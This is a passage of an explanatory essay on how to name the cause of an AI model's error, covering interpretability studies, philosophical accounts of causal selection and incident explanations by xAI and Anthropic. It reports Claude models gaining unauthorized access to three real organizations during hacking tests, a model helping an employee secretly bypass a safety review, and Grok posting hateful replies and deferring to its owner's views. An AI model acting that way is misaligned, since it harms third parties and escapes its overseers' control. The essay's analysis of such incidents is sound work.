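There is some evidence that the probe tracks which source the model used. When a question required memory and came with an irrelevant passage, answers that the probe attributed to the passage were wrong up to about 70% more often than the others. This is a correlation, because the researchers never changed the hidden states along the direction the probe reads to see whether the answer changed too. They present the probe as a diagnostic, and it needs little extra compute because it reads states that the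 model computes anyway. An investigator can treat its label as a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues use training to reduce the computation that interventions require. Their method learns to rank a model's components by how much they matter to an output. It needs pairs of inputs that lead to different answers, such as two versions of the returns page. At each training step, it draws a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components as they are on the first input. It replaces the others with their activations from the second input, then adjusts the ranking to better preserve the first answer. Because k keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for small and large sets of components. The method is named after Russian dolls because each set contains the smaller ones.

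Arora and colleagues' method averaged 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of such methods, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The benchmark covers 12 combinations of tasks and models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score is the average share of the gap between the right answer and the alternative that remains when only the top-ranked components keep their original activations. The complete model scores 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components typically produce a much larger gap than the whole model does, presumably because the method leaves out components that reduce the gap. Arora and colleagues consider the lack of an upper limit a flaw in the benchmark and add a second measure, which rewards finding a small set of components that gives the right answer. Their method also does well on this measure, though an older technique sometimes beats it.

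The method can also compare two versions of a model. To do this, it ranks groups of weights by how much changing them from one version's values to the other's affects a behavior. In a case study on two Llama models, restoring 1% or 2% of the weights to their values before instruction training undid one behavior the training had added. Scores on most of the ability tests stayed close to the trained model's.

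This goes further than swapping whole versions, which can't show which difference between them matters. The developer of the shop's model, for example, could search for the part of the update that made the assistant more likely to repeat an outdated figure. Finding it wouldn't identify the training examples that caused the change, but the developer would have a specific part of the update to examine.

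Every step changes the model and measures the result, so the method doesn't mistake information that can be read from the model for information the model used. Redundancy is a bigger problem, because the method looks for components that are enough to preserve the answer. If copying and recall would each be enough to produce "60", the method can select copying and rank recall low because recall adds little once copying is in place. The low rank wouldn't show that recall was inactive. The rankings also describe a whole set of examples, so they are evidence about a general tendency rather than about the answer one customer received.

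### Asking the model where its answer came from

The shop could also ask the assistant whether the 60 days came from the page. *Context or Knowledge* tested what determines a model's reply to such a question. The model might make a judgment after the fact, either by looking at the document again or by considering whether the answer fits what it knows. Or the reply might depend on something left over from producing the answer.

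The researchers edited the model's cache to tell these apart. While a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer. The attention mechanism uses them when the model processes later tokens. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the same question produces different cached values when it follows different documents.

The experiment used 155 candidate facts and four models, OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In each conversation, the model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to report whether its answer came from the "context" or from its own "knowledge". When the document was "The capital of France is Paris", the model answered "Paris" and reported "context". When it was "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model again answered "Paris" but reported "knowledge".

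The researchers first removed the document from the cache, or replaced it with another, after the model had answered. They left the stored state of the question and answer unchanged, then asked the model about the source. No report changed on any of the four models, even though the models could quote the new document when asked. This counts against the idea that a model decides what to report by looking at the document again.

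Next, they took two conversations with identical questions and answers but different documents, and copied the stored state of the question and answer from one to the other. Every report changed to match the conversation the state came from, although the document, answer and weights stayed the same. Copying state between conversations of the same type changed nothing. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports matched the conversation the state came from.

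The researchers also found which part of the state mattered on the two smaller models. For each layer, they computed a direction d, the average difference between the values stored after a supporting document and those stored after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting a multiple of d changed the report without changing the answer. At three times the natural difference, at least 98.9% of reports changed, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A change this large is open to the same objection as the factor of −0.7, so a further test is more convincing. When the researchers copied only the component along such directions, in both keys and values and at its natural size, 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's changed. Copying everything except that component changed only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's.

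This shows that the report depends on the stored state, which a probe alone could not have shown. It doesn't show that the state records where the answer came from. The researchers say the state could represent whether a relevant document was available, whether the model used it, or both. Their figures give some reason to suspect that it represents availability. In three of the four models, copying only the state of the question changed between 75% and 100% of reports, while copying only the state of the answer changed at most 3%. The state of the question is complete before the model writes the first word of its answer. But the model may choose its source while reading the question, in which case the state would also reflect use.

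A further experiment links this state to the models' answers. The researchers applied the same change while the models answered questions with documents that contradicted their memory. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered fact, even though the models were instructed to follow the document. Pushing towards the document, despite the opposite instruction, switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's version.

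In these cases, a change of source changes the answer, so it is visible. When the document and the weights both give "Paris", nobody knows which source the model used. The models reported "context" in those cases, but the study kept only conversations with that report, so it can't measure how often the report is true. An assistant that says it took the 60 days from the returns page may be right, but its reply could equally mean that a relevant page was available.

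### What CHIVE found about reading activations

Other tools turn activations into plain language. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of these tools help explain a model's behavior. They counted an explanation as good if it helps someone predict how the behavior will change when the prompt changes.

CHIVE is an automated system built to collect a large number of behaviors with tested causes. It samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and a second model picks out anything unexpected. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. Another model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

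In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic didn't use them as limits. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The agent traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

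The researchers took claims from these experiments that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some versions of the test, it could also use one of three tools up to five times: activation oracles, which answer questions about activations; natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words; or sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labeled features.

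None of the tools improved the predictions for the two models studied, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. This was true whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and it remained true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's instructions and settings.

The tools did sometimes help. In the random-number case, one tool's output described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output missed the cause or misled the agent. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the true claims.

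This is good evidence that finding information inside a model is not enough to establish what caused its output. A tool might show that the shop's assistant is representing a 60-day return period, but that would be true whether the assistant had copied the figure from its context or recalled it from its weights.

Activations may contain evidence about causes despite this result. The tools could only read activations, and the test deliberately excluded patching because changing the model's internal state comes close to running the experiment that the agent is supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well even a perfect tool could do. Most of the behaviors were also fairly simple, and every claim was about an edit to the prompt. No claim was about whether a fact came from the weights or the context, so CHIVE neither tests nor contradicts the probe of Brink and colleagues.

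The same kinds of tool have worked better in tests where researchers trained a model to hide a secret. In those tests, the activations contain something that isn't in the input, and an investigator can notice it. This suggests that the tools may be more useful for finding something the weights have added than for judging which part of a visible prompt mattered. At the shop, the figure is in both places, so seeing it in the activations wouldn't show what caused the output.

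Many of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools when it assesses its own models. Karvonen and colleagues conclude in their summary that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as suggestive evidence until an intervention confirms them. They add that a statement about what a model believed often implies a causal claim. For example, saying that a model thought it had permission suggests that it would have behaved differently if it hadn't thought so.

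### Predicting one's own behavior

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Two Qwen models improved considerably, even on types of questions they hadn't trained on. They predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

The models may have learned to predict their own behavior by consulting their internal state, so the researchers trained other models on the same data for comparison. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen3-8B did, and the reverse was also true. The researchers found no sign that a model has better access to the causes of its behavior than an outsider with the same information.

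This is consistent with *Context or Knowledge*, in which the models' reports clearly depended on their internal state. A report can depend on internal state and still contain only what an outsider could work out. For example, someone who saw a relevant document in the conversation would also have guessed "context".

Free-form explanations were less reliable than yes-or-no predictions. After training, the models' explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger models, because the explanations were confident and specific about changes that often made no difference. An assistant's account of its mistake can still suggest which edit to try first.

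### Cases where both sources agree

None of these studies took a case where both sources gave the same answer and silenced one route while holding the other at its actual value. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study, cited by Brink and colleagues, in which Zhao and colleagues found that facts from the context and facts from the weights travel through largely separate attention circuits, are present at the same time, and don't directly suppress each other. If that also holds when the sources agree, the model probably still recalls the answer from its weights while copying it from the context, and the shop's wrong answer is more likely a case of overdetermination than of preemption. But Zhao and colleagues studied cases where the sources conflicted, and even if recall continues, it may be too weak to have produced the answer by itself.

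A direct test would start with questions that only one source can answer and use patching to find the components that copy from the document and those that recall from the weights. Researchers could check these components on questions where the two sources conflict, since silencing recall should make the model follow the document more often. They could then run the two decisive tests on questions where the sources agree. Because recall has several parts, they would have to silence whole groups of components. They would also have to keep the replacement activations within the model's normal range, because in earlier versions of the experiments in *Context or Knowledge*, adding even random changes to the stored keys altered the models' reports.

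The shop can't run this test on a model it rents, but the model's developer could if the shop had saved the conversation and the page. If the model had only copied, the number the customer read would have come from the web team's page, and the figure in the weights would have gone unused.

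## When the largest cause is not the one to name

Suppose the developer ran that test, and the shop measured everything else it could. It would then seem natural to name whichever factor had the largest effect. This rule looks fair because it appears to leave no room for anyone's interests. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A factor's effect is the amount by which the output, or its probability, would change if the factor were different.
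2. Investigators can compare these effects on one scale.
3. People who ask for "the cause" want to know what mattered most, and the factor with the largest effect is what mattered most.

The first premise works only with realistic alternatives, such as last month's model version or a corrected version of the retrieved page. But deciding which alternatives are realistic requires a judgment about what is usual or proper, and that judgment can determine which effect is largest.

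Even when investigators agree on the alternatives, the comparison can end in a tie. Suppose an assistant insults a customer only because the prompt tells it to match the customer's tone and the model tends to take such instructions too far. Removing either the instruction or the tendency would prevent the insult, so their effects are equal, but most people would still pick one as the cause.

The third premise is the weakest. The shop can use the largest removal effect to decide which repair to make first, but that effect doesn't show why this month was worse than last month or who should pay for the mistake. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists have suggested three other grounds for choosing a cause: how abnormal the factor was, how good a place it is to intervene, and who was responsible for it.

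### Abnormal factors

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré proposed that people's judgments about causes depend partly on how normal each condition was. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) explains this by which alternatives people imagine. A student who failed a test would have avoided failing if a lion had eaten her teacher, but she is more likely to think about how much she drank the night before.

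When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they tend to change whatever was abnormal. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. People who read that he had left work early completed a sentence beginning "if only" by having him leave at the regular time. Those who read that he had taken an unusual route had him take the usual one.

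People show the same habit when they name causes. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk for the administrative staff. Professors aren't allowed to take them but often do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

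To test whether people were just blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories that leave nobody to blame. In one, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist gives the other signature the drug needs, and the patient recovers. People rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's, by 3.9 to 2.5. In another, two wires touch a battery and cause a short circuit, though only one of them belongs there. People rated the misplaced wire 4.9 and the other 2.7. The 327 philosophers in the study showed the same pattern.

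"Abnormal" here covers both the unusual and the improper, and the two can conflict. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) describe a version of the pen story in which the staff are allowed to take pens but never do, while the professors are not allowed to but always do. People still tended to name the professor as the cause. So even if outdated pages were common at the shop, people would probably still name the page, because a returns page ought to state the current policy. The model breaks no rule by repeating what it reads, since the shop bought it to do that.

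But whoever writes the rules can influence which factor gets named as the cause. A model supplier could contractually require customers to keep their documents up to date. Every outdated page would then be a breach, and the model's failure to notice old dates would look normal by comparison. People who disagree about the rules can also disagree about causes. Icard and colleagues mention a study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral views made opposing causal judgments about the same acts.

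### A score that depends on rarity

Icard and colleagues turned these patterns into a formula. It combines two properties of a factor C. Its necessity, N, is the probability that the output would not have occurred without C, with the other factors as they actually were. Its sufficiency, S, is the probability that the output occurs when C is present and the other factors vary as they normally do. The score is

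P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S

The formula is based on the idea that people imagine many cases, most of them normal. In cases without C, they check whether the output goes away, and in cases with C, they check whether the output follows. The score is the share of these checks that count in favor of C. If C is rare, people mostly imagine it absent, so the score depends mostly on whether C is necessary for the output.

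Suppose the output needs both C and another factor A. Then N is 1, S is P(A), and the score becomes

1 − P(C) + P(A)P(C)

This falls as C becomes more common, as long as A is not always present. (A sentence in a draft of Woodward's paper has it rising, but the formula printed beside that sentence gives a fall.)

In the example of the insult, suppose that 5% of prompts contain the line about matching the customer's tone, and 95% of the available models have the disposition to overdo it:

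- prompt line: 1 − 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9975
- disposition: 1 − 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975

Removing either factor would have prevented the insult. The prompt line scores about ten times as high only because the two factors differ in how common they are.

The result therefore depends on which cases the investigator counts. Suppose the investigator looks only at one shop, where every conversation in the past year had the prompt line and half ran on a model with the disposition. The line now scores 0.5 and the disposition scores 1. The formula doesn't solve this problem of choosing a population. When a factor is abnormal because it breaks a rule, there may be no frequency to count. Icard and colleagues assume only that P rises with people's overall sense of how normal something is, and leave open how people combine frequency with rules.

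The formula gives the opposite result when either factor would have been enough on its own. Removing C changes nothing because A is still there, so N is 0. C guarantees the output, so S is 1 and the score is P(C). With the first set of figures, the prompt line gets 0.05 and the disposition gets 0.95. At the shop, if the weights and the page would each have produced "60 days" alone, whichever was more usual would get the higher score.

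### Testing the reversal

This reversal was a new prediction, and Icard and colleagues ran two experiments to check it. They recruited 480 people online for each, and kept the 426 and 370 who answered simple questions about the story correctly. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy are both in a room. In another version, one person is enough to set it off. Billy either should or should not be there. The second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor in question caused the outcome:

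| | Rule followed | Rule broken | Likely event | Unlikely event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Both rows came out as predicted. Blame is a poor explanation for the second row, because people rated Billy as less of a cause when he broke the rule. None of the older measures of causal strength that Icard and colleagues examined predicts this drop. However, the experiments test only the direction of the effect, and the differences in the second row are less than one point.

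How much people see one factor as a cause also depends on how normal the other factor is. In an earlier study, a player won a game if a coin landed heads and two dice totaled more than a set number. People rated the coin as less of a cause when that number was 11 than when it was 2, though the coin toss was the same. Similarly, an operator's careless prompt could look less important in an incident report if the retrieved page was outrageous.

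Icard and colleagues present the score as a model of how people judge causes, and explicitly not as an account of what causal strength really is. It doesn't always predict those judgments correctly. Woodward describes an experiment with animated balls, in which one ball goes through a gate only if two others get past their blockers. The score predicts that when both are blocked, people will pick the ball that usually gets blocked, but participants were evenly split. An investigator faces a similar case when a correct answer needed both a current page and a cautious prompt, and the assistant had neither.

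Woodward also reports unpublished work on preemption, in which the frequency of each cause did not affect people's ratings. People gave the highest rating to the cause that produced the effect and a rating of zero to the backup. The score would therefore not apply to a wrong answer that the assistant had only copied from the page.

The normality explanation also has rivals. *Following the FAD*, a paper on ordinary causal judgments, presents evidence that two theories built on normality fail to match what people say about variations on a simple story. It uses the view that ordinary talk of causes is about responsibility to repair the theories.

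### The best place to intervene

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people have a good reason to name abnormal factors as causes, because these are usually the best ones to change. If a reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page, the author could have avoided rejection by using the word less. But few reviewers have this obsession, so a different reviewer is the more useful remedy for future papers.

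A second reason applies to systems that people have designed. In another of their stories, Lauren forgets to oil a factory's machines and one breaks down. Her colleague Jane could have oiled it, but that wasn't her job. People rated how much they agreed that each woman caused the breakdown on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 3.34 for Lauren and 0.37 for Jane. Making Jane oil the machines might cause new trouble, because the factory relies on her being somewhere else. Similarly, the shop could leave its outdated returns page online and tell the assistant to ignore it, but the assistant would then also ignore the right number once somebody corrected the page.

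Woodward thinks this rationale is better than the score where the two disagree. In his example, a malnourished patient dies of an infection. Malnutrition alone would not have killed her, but once she was malnourished, many different infections could have. Any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so the infection scores higher, and a death certificate would probably name it too. But feeding people would prevent more such deaths than fighting each infection separately. Woodward concludes that people who name the infection perhaps ought to revise that choice. He knows of no experiments on what people say in such cases.

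Suppose a model repeats whatever its documents say, however old they look, and its developer has a thousand customers, each with a different outdated page. In every incident, the page is the rare factor and gets the high score. But the developer could prevent many of the errors at once by training the model to check dates. If the developer only told customers to fix their pages, the model would still repeat the next page that went out of date.

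The best place to intervene also depends on who is asking, because different people can change different things. The shop rents its model and can't retrain it, so the page is still its best place to intervene. Woodward points out that most versions of this account consider only how frequent each factor is, when they should also consider how easy it is to change. Lightning is rare, but nobody can do much about it, and an operator often can't do much about the weights either.

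The easiest thing to change may not be the cause, though. OpenAI's quickest remedy for the goblins was a line in a system prompt, but the prompt had played no part in starting the habit. Hitchcock and Knobe's preference for restoring what is normal helps distinguish two kinds of repair. Deleting a bad instruction restores the earlier arrangement, while adding an instruction to suppress a trained habit introduces something new to compensate for it. The second kind can work very well, but its success is weak evidence about where the fault lies.

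### Who was responsible

According to Hitchcock and Knobe's summary, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the least cost. Holding that person responsible gives people an incentive to take cheap precautions.

Knowing who was responsible for what is especially useful when the cause is an omission. If a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die, people name the gardener as the cause because watering them was his job, even though the plants would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Woodward takes this example from Bebb and Beebee. The shop's page was out of date because nobody corrected it. The model's developer, the delivery driver and the customer all left it uncorrected, but only the web team had the task of correcting it. Without some idea of who should have done what, an investigator would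 have an endless list of omissions to choose from.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is a different notion, because it ignores whose job anything was.

Someone's responsibility for a component is not evidence that it affected the output. If the search had never retrieved the page that the web team neglected, the team would still have failed in its duty, but the page would have had no part in the answer. Responsibility also belongs to a person or a company rather than a component, so when one company trains the model, writes the prompt and runs the search, knowing that it is responsible doesn't help us choose which of the three to name.

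### What xAI said about Grok

That was roughly the situation at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. On July 8 its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Within about a week, xAI had given a different explanation for each of three kinds of bad output.

xAI blamed old instructions for Grok's posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement. Late on July 7, an update to code upstream of Grok restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post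 it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that with these lines in place, Grok went along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

This explanation rests on a comparison of the same model with and without the three lines. Ablating the lines is an intervention, so if the posts stopped without them, the lines were a cause. The update would also explain why the trouble began that night. The lines were also abnormal on both counts, since they were there for less than a day and xAI had meant to retire them.

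According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying language model. Removing lines from Grok's prompt can't show that the model wasn't to blame. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and another company's model might have responded to them with nothing worse than rude jokes. In that case, the difference would lie in the weights. Testing this would require giving several models the same lines and threads. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which could describe a disposition of the model as easily as the effect of an instruction.

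The explanation also gives little weight to the hateful posts in the threads, which were part of the input. The revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with evidence, so xAI evidently did not see that permission in itself as the problem.

In the second case, people asked Grok 4, a newer model, for its surname, and it sometimes answered "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement of July 15, which Willison (2025) quotes, the model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok's earlier behavior. xAI was therefore naming the retrieved context as the cause. The relevant contrast is the same search on an internet without the meme, where Grok would very plausibly have answered differently.

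That explanation leaves out where the meme came from and why a model would look up its own name and accept a joke as the answer. Grok's July 8 posts became material for the web, and the search returned that material, so the old instructions were an indirect cause of an answer that Grok gave after xAI had deleted them. xAI couldn't remove the meme from the internet, so it added a prompt instruction telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI thus changed a different factor from the one it had named, which was sensible because the instruction also covers future memes.

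In the third case, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". Willison had Grok repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found no mention of Musk in either. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it consulted a range of sources and wrote a long comparison. The behavior also varied by chance. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine".

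Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information about who built it and who owned that company. xAI gave much the same explanation. It changed the prompt to require independent analysis, but also treated the model as part of the problem. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a note in the revised prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

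This explanation compares Grok 4 with a model that doesn't infer its opinions from who owns it. Given the same prompt and question, such a model would presumably not have searched for Musk. The system prompt also contributed, even though it never mentioned him, because its opening line identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Deleting that line would show how much the search depended on it. The users' wording mattered too, and it was one of the things that differed among people who asked about the conflict that week. A user who wants a broader answer can change the wording, while xAI has to handle all the wordings that people will try.

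### Whether these grounds are excuses

With three grounds to choose from, a developer can probably justify naming a cause other than its model. It can say that the prompt was abnormal, that the prompt is the easiest thing to fix, or that an employee was responsible for the prompt. The Decoder questioned xAI's apology under the heading "A flimsy excuse".

xAI had given similar explanations before. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. As Fortune (2025) reported, an xAI executive attributed the change to a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". On another occasion, according to NDTV, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt.

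Each of these explanations could be true, but together they would still not explain why bad instructions keep reaching users. The cause the incidents share is probably the way xAI reviews changes to its prompts. That process may have been the same each time, and no single incident would make it look abnormal.

In a second case, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Capacity, the test prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Anthropic called this a "configuration error" (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic says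 Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, 2026), while Fortune (2026) said the models "broke out" of a test environment.

The two descriptions suggest different causes. "Configuration error" suggests a comparison with a closed setup, in which the models couldn't have reached any real organization. That comparison is sound, and the open connection was clearly abnormal. "Broke out" draws attention to the models and suggests a comparison with models that would have stayed inside. On Anthropic's account, this phrase is misleading because there was no barrier for the models to defeat.

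Anthropic's account does not settle whether another model would have noticed signs that the systems were real and stopped. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. If that is right, the false statement in the prompt explains a good deal of their behavior. A developer could test whether the weights also mattered by giving several models the same false statement in a closed environment that gradually comes to look real, and counting how often each one stops. If none stopped, there would be no difference between the models for the weights to explain, and the setup would be the better factor to name. If only some stopped, the weights would matter too, and fixing the setup would not be enough.

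Anthropic also said, "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone," although the misunderstanding involved another company. Accepting responsibility is to its credit, but it doesn't settle whether the fixes should include the models' training.

The best reply to the charge of excuse-making is Woodward's point that a causal question often has an objective answer once someone has stated it. xAI's answer to the clear question "Why did Grok start doing this on the night of July 7?" can be right or wrong, but it doesn't answer the equally clear question "Is this model safe with a different prompt?" An excuse of this kind is usually a true answer to a question the critics didn't ask. They can expose it by asking the developer to state the question, the alternative it compared with the actual case, and the result of the test.

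A developer can still choose the question that suits it. Others can ask different questions, but they can't always get the evidence to answer them. Because xAI's prompts were public, users could find the line about Musk and Trump themselves. The Decoder noted that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Outsiders could check part of the claim that the prompt was at fault, but not the claim that the model was not at fault. They would need access to the model and its training records to check the second claim, and a better theory of causation wouldn't be enough.

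### An engineer, an operator and a customer

In the shop's case, three people can ask what caused the wrong answer and rightly name three different factors.

An engineer at the company that trained the model wants to know whether the new version made the error more likely. She runs the same saved input on both versions and finds that the new one makes the error three times as often. She names the change in the weights between the two versions as the cause. The page had the larger removal effect, but the page was the same in both sets of runs, so it can't explain the difference.

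The shop's manager wants the next customer to hear the right number. Correcting the page takes a minute and eliminates the error. The page also didn't meet the shop's own standards, and the shop's staff maintain it. For the manager, the size of the effect, abnormality, ease of intervention and responsibility are all reasons to name the page as the cause. When these reasons agree, there is no need to decide which is best.

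The customer returned her boots after 45 days because the assistant had flatly promised her 60, and the shop refused the refund. She wants to know why she was given no reason to doubt the answer. She can name the system prompt's instruction to answer firmly, because with a neutral prompt the assistant would probably have added that the page looked old, and she would have checked. The shop chose to make its assistant sound certain without making sure that it was right. She could also name the retrieved page, since a correct one would have prevented the problem. Her choice hardly matters for the refund, because the shop is responsible for both.

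The same incident report can include all three answers, as long as it states the question each one answers. Problems arise when an answer to one person's question is used to answer another's. If the manager writes to the customer that the new model version caused the error, that may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the shop should keep its promise. If the engineer closes her investigation because the shop has corrected its page, the next shop with an outdated page and a firm prompt will get the same wrong answers.
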